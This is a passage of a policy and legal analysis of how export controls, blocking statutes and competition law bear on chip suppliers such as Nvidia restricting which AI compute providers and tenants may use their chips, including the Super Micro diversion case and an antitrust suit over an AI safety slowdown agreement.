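In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. One was Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

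The prosecutors say the group set up thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors, and that people used hair dryers to loosen serial-number labels and stick them on the dummies. If so, the case combines a false end-user statement with a staged inspection. Such a setup could fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels. It would be harder to fool one who logged in to the machines or queried the chips for their identity.

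Small shipments can also end up in the wrong place. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reported on an advanced Nvidia rack that had turned up in Shanghai. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia under licence in late 2025, as a sample. How it got to China remained unconfirmed. In 2024, BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

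Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has ended up in China. At about two kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, that would be around 750,000 chips. Their public evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Some of this gap has legitimate causes, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers that went through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, about the price of an AI server and far more than an ordinary one. The statistics are good evidence of large-scale diversion, but the 1.5-gigawatt estimate also depends on their firm's private data.

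Companies reacted to the November rule before BIS could have inspected much. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. Nvidia had reportedly already gone beyond what the law required by setting its partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Honest providers have probably changed their behaviour most, since the rule adds little risk for smugglers who already faced prison.

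### Laws that forbid compliance

A government that objects to another country's export rules can make it illegal to obey them. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, on the grounds that they were American-owned or used American technology. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to deliver the compressors it had promised. Dresser France delivered them, and the United States cut it off from American goods and technology. In the same dispute, a Dutch court ordered another American-owned company to deliver its equipment or pay 10,000 guilders a day, and rejected the US embargo as an excuse. President Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

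Since 1996, the EU's blocking statute has forbidden European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but enforcing it depends on proof of motive. In a 2021 case over Deutsche Telekom's decision to end an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may generally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company acted to comply with the US sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason. The court also told national judges to weigh the losses that the company would face for violating the sanctions.

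China's version could affect compute providers directly. Rules from January 2021 let its commerce ministry order companies not to comply with a foreign law that improperly interferes with Chinese trade, and let a Chinese company sue for damages if it loses money because someone complied. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, forbids any organisation from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies or citizens. In May 2025, after BIS had warned companies worldwide about using Huawei's AI chips, the ministry said anyone who helped enforce the American measures might be breaking that law.

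A Malaysian provider that cuts off a Chinese tenant to comply with section 744.24 could therefore face a claim in a Chinese court. If it has no assets in China, it can probably ignore a judgment against it, and it needs Nvidia's next chips more than it needs the tenant. A provider with a Chinese parent, Chinese investors or a data centre in Shanghai has much more to lose. Such a provider may look for a commercial reason to end the contract, as Deutsche Telekom could, or let the contract expire.

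The January conditions create a similar problem for Chinese buyers of H200s, who must supply information on their tenants that the exporter passes to BIS. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If Chinese officials treated BIS as such a body, a Chinese provider would need their approval to supply this information.

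## Competition law limits on suppliers' restrictions

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) overrides private contracts, so a court will refuse to enforce a use restriction that violates it, even against a buyer who agreed to the restriction and then broke it. The supplier may also have to pay for the harm the restriction caused. In the United States, a successful private claimant receives three times its proven loss. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

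Lawyers call a limit that a supplier places on its own buyers a vertical restraint, because the firms are at different levels of the supply chain. An agreement among rival suppliers is a horizontal restraint, and courts judge it much more harshly. A weapons plant refused by one lathe maker can buy from another, unless all the lathe makers have agreed to refuse.

### A television maker and its shops

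Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 courts have read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs all the circumstances to decide whether a restraint harms competition. A few practices, such as price-fixing among rivals, are illegal *per se*, regardless of the circumstances or justification.

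Between 1967 and 1977 this automatic ban covered many restrictions on resale. In a 1967 case about Schwinn bicycles, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could not limit where or to whom dealers resold goods once it had given up title to them. If a lathe maker had barred A from reselling to weapons plants, a court would have found the restriction illegal without examining its effects.

The Court changed its position in a dispute between Sylvania, a television maker, and Continental, a successful San Francisco dealer. Sylvania's share of national sales had fallen to 1% or 2%, and in 1962 it began selling through fewer, better shops, each allowed to sell Sylvania sets only from approved addresses. By 1965 its share was about 5%. The two companies fell out when Sylvania approved another shop about a mile from Continental. Continental then moved sets to a new store in Sacramento without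 permission, and Sylvania ended Continental's franchises. A jury applying the Schwinn rule awarded Continental $591,505, trebled by law to $1,774,515.

In *Continental T. V., Inc. v. GTE Sylvania Inc.* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled for Sylvania and abandoned the Schwinn rule. The Court saw no economic reason why a restriction's legality should depend on whether title had passed. Restricting dealers reduces competition between sellers of the same brand, but it can strengthen competition between brands, which the Court called "the primary concern of antitrust law". A dealer with no competing Sylvania dealer nearby has more reason to spend money on advertising and repairs, and customers who dislike the price can buy another brand. In 2007 the Court extended the rule of reason to minimum resale prices.

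Courts now usually apply the rule in three steps. First, the claimant must show that the restraint substantially harms competition. For a vertical restraint, this normally means proving that the supplier has market power, meaning it can make buyers accept terms they would refuse in a competitive market. The supplier then gives a reason why the restraint helps competition, and the claimant can reply that a less restrictive measure would work as well. Most claims fail at the first step, and a claim against the lathe maker's weapons clause almost certainly would, because the clause leaves rival lathe makers free to compete. A supplier with more than 80% of a market has less protection, because a buyer that rejects its terms may have no good alternative.

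Safety can be a legitimate reason for a vertical restraint. In *Sylvania*, the Court noted that the law increasingly holds manufacturers responsible for the safety of their products, and it cited *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970). In *Tripoli*, an appeals court let a maker of professional hair products forbid wholesalers to sell them to the public, partly because untrained users might hurt themselves and sue. A medical-device maker that fears unsafe reuse could rely on this case. A machine-tool maker that bans weapons work has a weaker argument, because people injured by a weapon are unlikely to win damages from the company whose tools helped make it.

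### Tying and exclusive dealing

Tying means selling one product only to buyers who also take another, or who agree not to get the other from anyone else. IBM did this when it required customers who leased its machines to use its punch cards. American courts treat a tie as almost automatically illegal if the seller has market power over the first product and the tie affects a significant amount of trade in the second. In exclusive dealing, a buyer promises not to buy from the seller's rivals. Courts consider how much of the market this closes to those rivals and for how long, and they rarely object if the share is below about 30% or 40%.

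Selling GPUs only to compute providers that also buy the chip supplier's network switches would be tying, and barring those providers from installing AMD's chips would be exclusive dealing. In September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users who accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to get computing capacity only from Microsoft's cloud, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

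A ban on dangerous tenants does not by itself bring the supplier any sales, but enforcing it could. A supplier that audits providers to check on their tenants may also learn which tenants are moving to a rival's chips, and it could delay its next delivery to punish any provider that helps them move. A claimant would then have the beginnings of an exclusive-dealing case.

### Kodak's spare parts

Kodak sold high-volume photocopiers and microfilm equipment in competition with companies such as Xerox, IBM and Canon. Its parts did not fit other makes. In the early 1980s independent firms began to service Kodak machines, and some customers found their service cheaper and better than Kodak's. Kodak stopped selling copier parts to the independent firms in 1985 and microfilm parts in 1986, and it persuaded the outside companies that made many of its parts not to sell to them either. There was also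 evidence that Kodak sold parts to other buyers only if they agreed not to use independent service. Eleven of the independent firms sued Kodak.

In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Kodak could not defeat the case without a trial by arguing that it had no market power over copiers and therefore could have none over parts and service. Kodak's reasoning was that customers would buy a Xerox next time if its repairs became too expensive. But owners who had already bought a Kodak were locked in by the cost of replacing it. If replacing a copier would cost $20,000 and fairly priced repairs for the rest of its life would cost $10,000, Kodak could charge nearly $30,000 for repairs before the owner had a reason to switch. New buyers might not protect themselves, since few could work out the lifetime cost of repairs in advance. Kodak had nearly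 100% of the parts market and 80% to 95% of the service market, and there was no evidence that its equipment sales had dropped after it raised service prices.

The independents withdrew their tying claim before closing arguments and relied instead on section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolisation. In 1995 they persuaded the jury that Kodak had used its control of parts to monopolise service. The jury put their lost profits at about $12.2 million on service and $11.8 million on sales of used equipment, which came to $71.8 million after trebling. The judge also ordered Kodak to sell them parts for ten years. In *Image Technical Services, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Co* (1997), the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding of monopolisation, but it reversed part of the judgment and told the trial judge to amend the parts order.

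Kodak argued in its defence that it had to control the quality of repairs. The Ninth Circuit agreed that a legitimate business reason can excuse a monopolist, but found that the jury had enough evidence to treat this reason as a pretext. Kodak had adopted its parts policy only after an independent firm won a contract with the State of California. It also let customers repair their own machines, although an untrained customer could do as much damage as an independent technician.

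Kodak also relied on its 220 patents, but they covered only 65 of the thousands of parts it was withholding. The Ninth Circuit accepted that protecting patents is normally a good reason to refuse a sale, but not when patents played no real part in the decision. In 2000 the Federal Circuit disagreed in a similar case about Xerox, holding that a patent holder's motives for refusing to sell a patented part hardly matter. A chip supplier that withheld patented modules would be in a much stronger position under the Federal Circuit's rule.

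Later courts have made *Kodak* hard for plaintiffs to use. Faegre Drinker's *The Fall of the Kodak Aftermarket Doctrine* (2004), a law firm's article, described it as dying slowly in the lower courts. Arnold & Porter's *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co* (2012) counted it as one of only two cases in twenty years in which the Supreme Court had sided with an antitrust plaintiff. Several appeals courts accept a claim like the independents' only if the maker changed its policy after customers had bought the equipment, or hid the policy from them. A chip supplier therefore takes less risk if it states its tenant rules before the sale than if it threatens to withhold parts to impose new rules on a provider that already owns thousands of its servers.

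### The European rules on customers and dominance

EU law is stricter than US law about limits on whom a buyer may resell to. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and a 2022 regulation exempts most agreements between a supplier and a buyer if each has no more than 30% of its market. But an agreement generally loses the exemption if it limits the customers to whom the buyer may sell, with exceptions such as for territories that the supplier reserves for one distributor. A lathe maker with 10% of the market could ban resale to a whole class of buyers in the United States with little legal risk, but in the EU it would have to justify the ban.

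The European Commission's guidelines accept that such a ban may be necessary to comply with a public prohibition on selling dangerous substances to certain customers for safety or health reasons. The weapons clause is therefore more likely to be allowed where a government already forbids the sale. The guidelines apply the same rules to goods bought to be rented out, which describes a compute provider's servers. It is less clear whether a tenant counts as a customer for the chips, since the provider keeps them and sells the tenant computing time. Either way, Nvidia's market share is too high for the exemption.

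Article 102 forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, and EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50%. In *Hilti* (1991), an EU court considered a maker of nail guns that had made it hard for customers to buy its cartridge strips without also buying its nails. Hilti said that rivals' nails were unsafe in its guns. The court noted that Britain, where the dispute arose, had safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. The court held that a dominant company should not act on its own to drive out products it considers dangerous.

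*Hilti* would make it harder for a dominant chip supplier to justify banning tenants on safety grounds. The supplier could argue that Hilti profited from its rule by selling more nails, whereas turning tenants away may reduce chip sales. It could also argue that no authority yet judges whether an AI developer is safe, though this argument will get weaker as governments pass AI safety laws.

### Rivals that refuse together

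A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone, or to deal only on agreed terms. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, holding that designers could not band together to punish copying even if it was illegal. The Court saw no need to hear evidence about the harm that copying did. In 1985 it limited this automatic ban, mainly to groups that have market power or control something their target needs to compete. Nvidia, AMD and Google would almost certainly be such a group if they acted together on AI chips.

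The scheme in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) resembles an AI safety standard more closely. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave its seal to those it approved. It twice refused the seal to Radiant Burners, which said that the tests were not objective and that its burner was safer than approved ones. Gas utilities in the association then refused to supply homes with gas for use in the burner. The lower courts dismissed the company's claim, but the Supreme Court held that the company had alleged an illegal boycott and could proceed. Rivals can usually write safety standards together if the process is open and each firm then decides for itself whom to supply. The alleged scheme was unlawful because the utilities had agreed to cut off the gas.

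The Court addressed a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. An industry that disagrees has to ask Congress to change the law.

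### The suit over an AI slowdown

AI developers now face a similar claim. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day. On 18 September four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which left subscribers with less for their money.

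In their complaint, the plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They had no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for one. The next day its policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead.

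The plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns, and after *Professional Engineers* they have little need to. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Proving an agreement will be harder. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and rivals who behave alike without agreeing to do so break no law. Praising a proposal to slow down is not the same as agreeing how much to slow and for how long. The plaintiffs can cite the weeks of joint work if they can find out what it involved. They also have to show a loss, which may be difficult because they sued six days after the essay, although they say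 the coordination began to take shape in July. In early December the suit was less than three months old, too early for a court to have decided whether there was an unlawful agreement.

Regulators have acted against agreements to slow technology before. In 1969 the US government sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies were delaying a safety improvement, whereas the AI companies say that delay itself improves safety. Section 1 makes no obvious allowance for that difference.

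### Proposals for an exemption

Several senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust protection, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration objected that the leading companies would use the exemption to keep out challengers, as indicated by the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks until the federal government takes charge.

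Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited *Professional Engineers* and warned that once regulators weigh safety against competition, they will go on to weigh other social goals too. At least one thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

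Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it would challenge their plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue. The Defense Production Act goes further by allowing the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and giving those who carry them out a defence to antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. For chip suppliers, it may be the closest thing to an antitrust exemption that does not need a new law.

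### One ban, imposed three ways

Suppose no compute provider may rent chips to a tenant that trains large AI models until the tenant has passed an outside safety test.

If one supplier imposes the ban alone, it will probably survive in the United States. Since 1919 the Supreme Court has let a seller announce its terms and refuse buyers who won't follow them, provided it is not trying to create or keep a monopoly. Putting the ban into a contract makes it an agreement, which a court would judge under the rule of reason. Nvidia might have trouble because it develops AI models and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so a tenant that failed the test could argue that Nvidia was protecting those investments. The supplier would want to use an independent tester and apply the same rule to companies it partly owns, because uneven treatment helped to defeat Kodak's defence. In the EU it would also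 have to explain why *Hilti* does not apply.

If Nvidia, AMD and Google agree on the ban, it is a group boycott, and under *Professional Engineers* their safety motive will not justify it. Each could lawfully adopt the ban after another did, provided they had no understanding between them. But the slowdown suit shows how plaintiffs can present a series of public statements as an offer and an acceptance. The suppliers would be safer if they helped an open standards body write the test and each decided separately what to do about tenants that fail it.

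If a government orders the ban, American suppliers that obey have a good defence in American courts, which have distinguished orders from permission. In 1970 a federal court dismissed a claim against oil companies that had refused to supply a refiner, because Venezuela's government had forbidden the sales. But in *Continental Ore* (1962), the Supreme Court refused to protect a company that had shut a rival out of the Canadian market while acting as the Canadian government's purchasing agent, because there was no evidence that the government had told it to exclude the rival. EU law similarly excuses conduct only when national law leaves a company no choice.

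The defence therefore covers only what the order requires. It protects a supplier that refuses chips under the November 2026 rule on remote access, but a supplier that also sets a quota for non-Chinese tenants, as Nvidia reportedly did, has to justify the quota separately. One government's order may also not be a defence in another country. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China approved the deal on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, after US export rules had kept Nvidia from selling its best chips in China for three years, the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law and the conditions of that approval.

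## What chip suppliers require of AI compute providers

A supplier acting alone has a good deal of legal freedom to choose its customers, and Nvidia used that freedom repeatedly in 2026. Nvidia and its resellers set conditions on who could buy its chips, on monitoring, and on who could rent the chips afterwards. Nvidia has published the commercial outline of only one of these arrangements. Almost everything else known about them comes from unnamed newspaper sources, and Nvidia has mostly declined to comment.

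### Which companies may buy

In July 2026 Nvidia more than halved the number of customers in Asia that it allows to buy its AI chips, according to a Financial Times report that cited three people with knowledge of the matter (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). Under pressure from Washington, Nvidia drew up a new list of approved buyers and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, the places that had come up most often in cases of diverted chips. It sent field inspectors and phoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine (Morales 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). Excluded companies can reapply if they make changes. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half*, describes the list as internal, so outsiders cannot see who is on it.

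These checks cover only the first buyer. The lathe maker would have learned more about A from them but nothing about B, though an approved buyer that resells carelessly risks being removed from the list. The inspections may still have helped a lot in Southeast Asia, where the US government had hardly any officers.

### Where the chips are

Providers in Southeast Asia must now register with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's system for monitoring its chips, to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* attributes this to a Bloomberg report of November 2026, and Nvidia was not immediately available for comment. Nvidia described monitoring software of this kind as optional when announcing it in December 2025. A provider can still decline to register, but it then goes without partner status, which is useful to a provider looking for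 tenants and loans because Nvidia publicises its partners by name, including Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison in Indonesia and YTL in Malaysia.

Monitoring can catch some tricks that would fool an inspector. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case could not have sent readings from a GPU. But a chip in a Malaysian data centre sends the same location data whether a local bank or a Chinese AI company is renting it. A provider that buys through a distributor and never seeks partner status also appears to stay outside the system.

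### The AI Compute Partnership

Nvidia's most ambitious attempt to influence who rents its chips is the AI Compute Partnership, which also offers financial support to cloud providers. Small cloud companies struggle to borrow for new data centres, and Nvidia said in its July 2026 announcement that even long-term commitments from their customers may not persuade lenders. Under the partnership, Nvidia supports the provider's credit. In return, it takes a share of the revenue from the supported capacity, in addition to the price of the chips.

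The credit support is mainly a promise to rent back whatever capacity the provider cannot sell, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026). Two early participants were Sharon AI, which planned to install up to 40,000 GPUs, and Firmus, which is building a campus for up to 170,000 GPUs on the Indonesian island of Batam. Sharon AI's agreement runs for six years, Converge Digest reports.

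According to The American Bazaar, which drew on reports by the Wall Street Journal and Reuters, Nvidia told some providers that they could rent the chips only to customers it had approved. Nvidia also signalled that it wanted several smaller AI companies in each data centre instead of one large buyer. Its announcement does not mention any control over who rents the chips. Some providers objected that they should choose their own customers. Nvidia employees worried about how much control the company would have over other firms' businesses, and about attracting antitrust scrutiny. In August, less than two months after the launch, Nvidia reportedly put some of the deals on hold.

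Nvidia denied pausing the partnership. It told Tom's Hardware that the model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand" (*Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*). This statement does not rule out that some deals are on hold, and it does not address the reported approval of tenants.

Nvidia had an ordinary commercial reason to want to approve tenants. If a data centre with 40,000 GPUs has one tenant and that tenant fails, Nvidia may have to rent all the GPUs itself. That would cost about $2.5 billion a year at $7.19 per GPU per hour, the market rate for a comparable chip in late November. With ten equal tenants, one failure would leave 4,000 GPUs idle, which would cost about $250 million a year to rent. A bank guaranteeing the same debt would also ask about the tenants. But Nvidia, unlike a bank, also sells the chips and has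 invested in some of the tenants' rivals.

Nvidia's financial hold on providers goes beyond the partnership. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia's role to that of a central bank. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has disclosed up to $32 billion of possible commitments to buy capacity from neoclouds, which take effect only if the provider finds financing, builds the data centre and wins Nvidia's approval.

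### A ceiling on Chinese tenants

Providers outside the partnership faced a cruder limit. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was requiring them to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Five people described the rule to the newspaper. Nvidia's sales force and regional teams passed it on orally, and it applied only to new contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the rule as global.

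Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the rule when the news agency AFP asked. Later reports say Nvidia itself had stated the rule, so its existence is fairly well established, though nobody has published its wording.

The accounts differ on what the 51% measures. The Financial Times referred to services, CNBC to GPUs, and *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) to revenue. Suppose a provider rents 5,500 older GPUs to Chinese tenants at $2 an hour and 4,500 new ones to other tenants at $7. Its Chinese tenants have 55% of the GPUs but provide only 26% of the revenue, so the provider breaks the rule if the 51% measures GPUs and complies if it measures revenue.

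Nvidia's ceiling also bears little relation to the threshold in the US rule on remote access. A provider with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to one Chinese company and stay under Nvidia's ceiling, though that is almost 15 times the number that requires a US licence. A provider that rented all of its 300 B200s to the same company would exceed Nvidia's ceiling but stay under the US threshold.

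An oral rule gives a Chinese court or an antitrust claimant less to quote than a written one would, which may or may not be why Nvidia spread it by word of mouth. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about the report, said she was not aware of it and hoped for a "non-discriminatory business environment".

### Customer lists, and sellers that refuse any Chinese tenant

In late November The Information reported that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Faisal, who relays the report, adds that Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. The evidence for this requirement is weaker than the evidence for the 51% rule.

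A customer list is only as reliable as the provider that writes it, and it covers a single point in time. CoreWeave's list would stay fairly accurate because its contracts are long. A provider that rents by the hour to anyone with a credit card can estimate demand months ahead but cannot name the customers.

Under the same reported terms, Nvidia can reclaim chips if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. This looks like a way to manage scarcity, because the idle chips could go to a provider with tenants waiting. The reported trigger is delay, so this term would not let Nvidia reclaim chips from a provider that opened on time and then rented to a forbidden tenant.

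Resellers of Nvidia's chips impose the strictest condition. They have told neoclouds that they will not supply GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report that cites two people and is relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia did not immediately respond to CNBC. The sellers may well have acted on their own, because banning all Chinese tenants means they don't have to work out whether a provider exceeds the limit in the November rule. But the ban also excludes the small rentals that the US government chose not to restrict.

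Prices moved within days, and the hourly rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced data-centre chips, fell by about 7% in a month. Thousands of B300s went on sale after the rule took effect, many of them originally intended for data centres serving Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, Faisal reports.

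That estimate helps explain why Nvidia's conditions are so uneven. Nvidia was willing to irritate its partners over approval of tenants under the partnership because that approval protected its own money. Limits on Chinese tenants cost Nvidia sales, and they came only as Washington pressed harder.

### Refusing the next order

All these conditions, except the reported right to reclaim chips, depend on the supplier's ability to deny the provider further chips, money or partner status. Like an equipment maker that withholds parts, Nvidia can do this without suing or even having a contract with the provider, because a provider that bought through a server maker still wants the next generation of chips. While demand exceeds supply, refusing a provider also costs Nvidia little, since it can sell the same chips to someone else.

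The 51% rule covers only new contracts, so it affects a provider only when the provider next wants to expand. A provider that rents 16,000 of its 20,000 GPUs to Chinese tenants would not have to evict any of them. If Nvidia agrees to count the planned expansion, the provider can bring its Chinese share down to 49% by adding about 12,700 GPUs and renting them all to other customers. If it has no plans to expand, its Chinese tenants can stay until the chips wear out.

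Refusing to supply a buyer also works poorly when the buyer can get chips elsewhere, as the resale of B300s now allows. A company that buys them second-hand has not dealt with Nvidia's sales team and may never appear on any customer list. Refusal can also be indiscriminate. Nvidia's reported halt on shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*, 2026) held up deliveries even to providers with no Chinese tenants.

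### Buyers who passed the checks

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows that inspections may not settle whether chips have been diverted. Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had since bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products, and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia replied that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and that it had no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. It also said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

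Nvidia's inspectors were checking for smuggling, but Chinese companies could have been using the chips even if every chip was where it should have been. At the time, a Singaporean company could legally rent out GPUs in Malaysia or Indonesia to a Chinese tenant.

Ownership has been at least as hard to check as location. In *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, Haslam (November 2026) reported that two Californian buyers of Nvidia's advanced chips have Chinese parent companies. One is among Nvidia's "preferred partners", and the other changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. Nvidia's new list for Asia would not have covered either company, and the first company's partner status evidently did not guarantee that anyone had checked who owned it.

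Buyers also have a growing reason to cheat. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million by early November. As Nvidia and its resellers become stricter, an approved buyer can earn more by selling its place in the queue.

### What providers forbid their tenants

Nvidia cannot remove a tenant directly, so it depends on providers to enforce its conditions. Providers already have their own rules, usually in an acceptable-use policy that tenants accept when they open an account.

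In 2025, the big cloud providers' policies mostly dealt with crime and nuisance. Amazon's banned illegal or fraudulent activity, incitement to violence or terrorism, child sexual abuse material, attacks on other people's computers and bulk unsolicited email. Microsoft's was similar and also restricted uses in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, much like Google's ban on "high risk activities". All three companies required written approval for cryptocurrency mining. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave publish broadly similar policies, although large tenants negotiate their own contracts.

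Some clouds have separate rules for AI. Amazon's forbade customers to use its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. But these rules apply only to AI services that the cloud itself offers, such as access to a finished model. A tenant that rents bare GPUs to train its own model has to obey only the general policy, and the general policies of the three largest clouds did not mention training dangerous models.

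Amazon's customer agreement also contained a strong flow-down clause, which required a tenant to make sure its own users complied and to cut off any user it found breaking the terms. This kind of clause matters for neoclouds whose tenants rent the capacity out again. With such a clause, CoreWeave would have to rely on Microsoft to police Microsoft's own customers. It could hardly afford to punish Microsoft for failing to, because Microsoft supplied 62% of its revenue in 2024.

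There are no good public figures on how often providers enforce these terms. EU law requires larger hosting companies to publish yearly reports on content moderation, but those cover material such as illegal files and websites, so they contain little about tenants cut off for what they were computing. Providers probably act most readily against abuse that costs them money. Thieves who break into cloud accounts often use them to mine cryptocurrency and leave someone else with the bill. Google examined 50 recently compromised cloud instances in 2021 and found that attackers had used 86% of them for mining. A provider can often recognise mining from a tenant's traffic to known mining pools, without reading any files.

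Publicly known cases of a large cloud provider cutting off an established customer are rare, and the best-known ones followed a scandal. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler asked a federal court to restore its service, and the court refused within two weeks. Parler was back online with another host about a month after the suspension.

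In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The surveillance system had been running since 2022, but Microsoft acted only after the report. Microsoft said that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that it had investigated using its own business records without looking at the customer's content. According to the Guardian's sources, the Israeli unit moved the data within days of the first report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

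## Whether such terms could be enforced against AI compute providers

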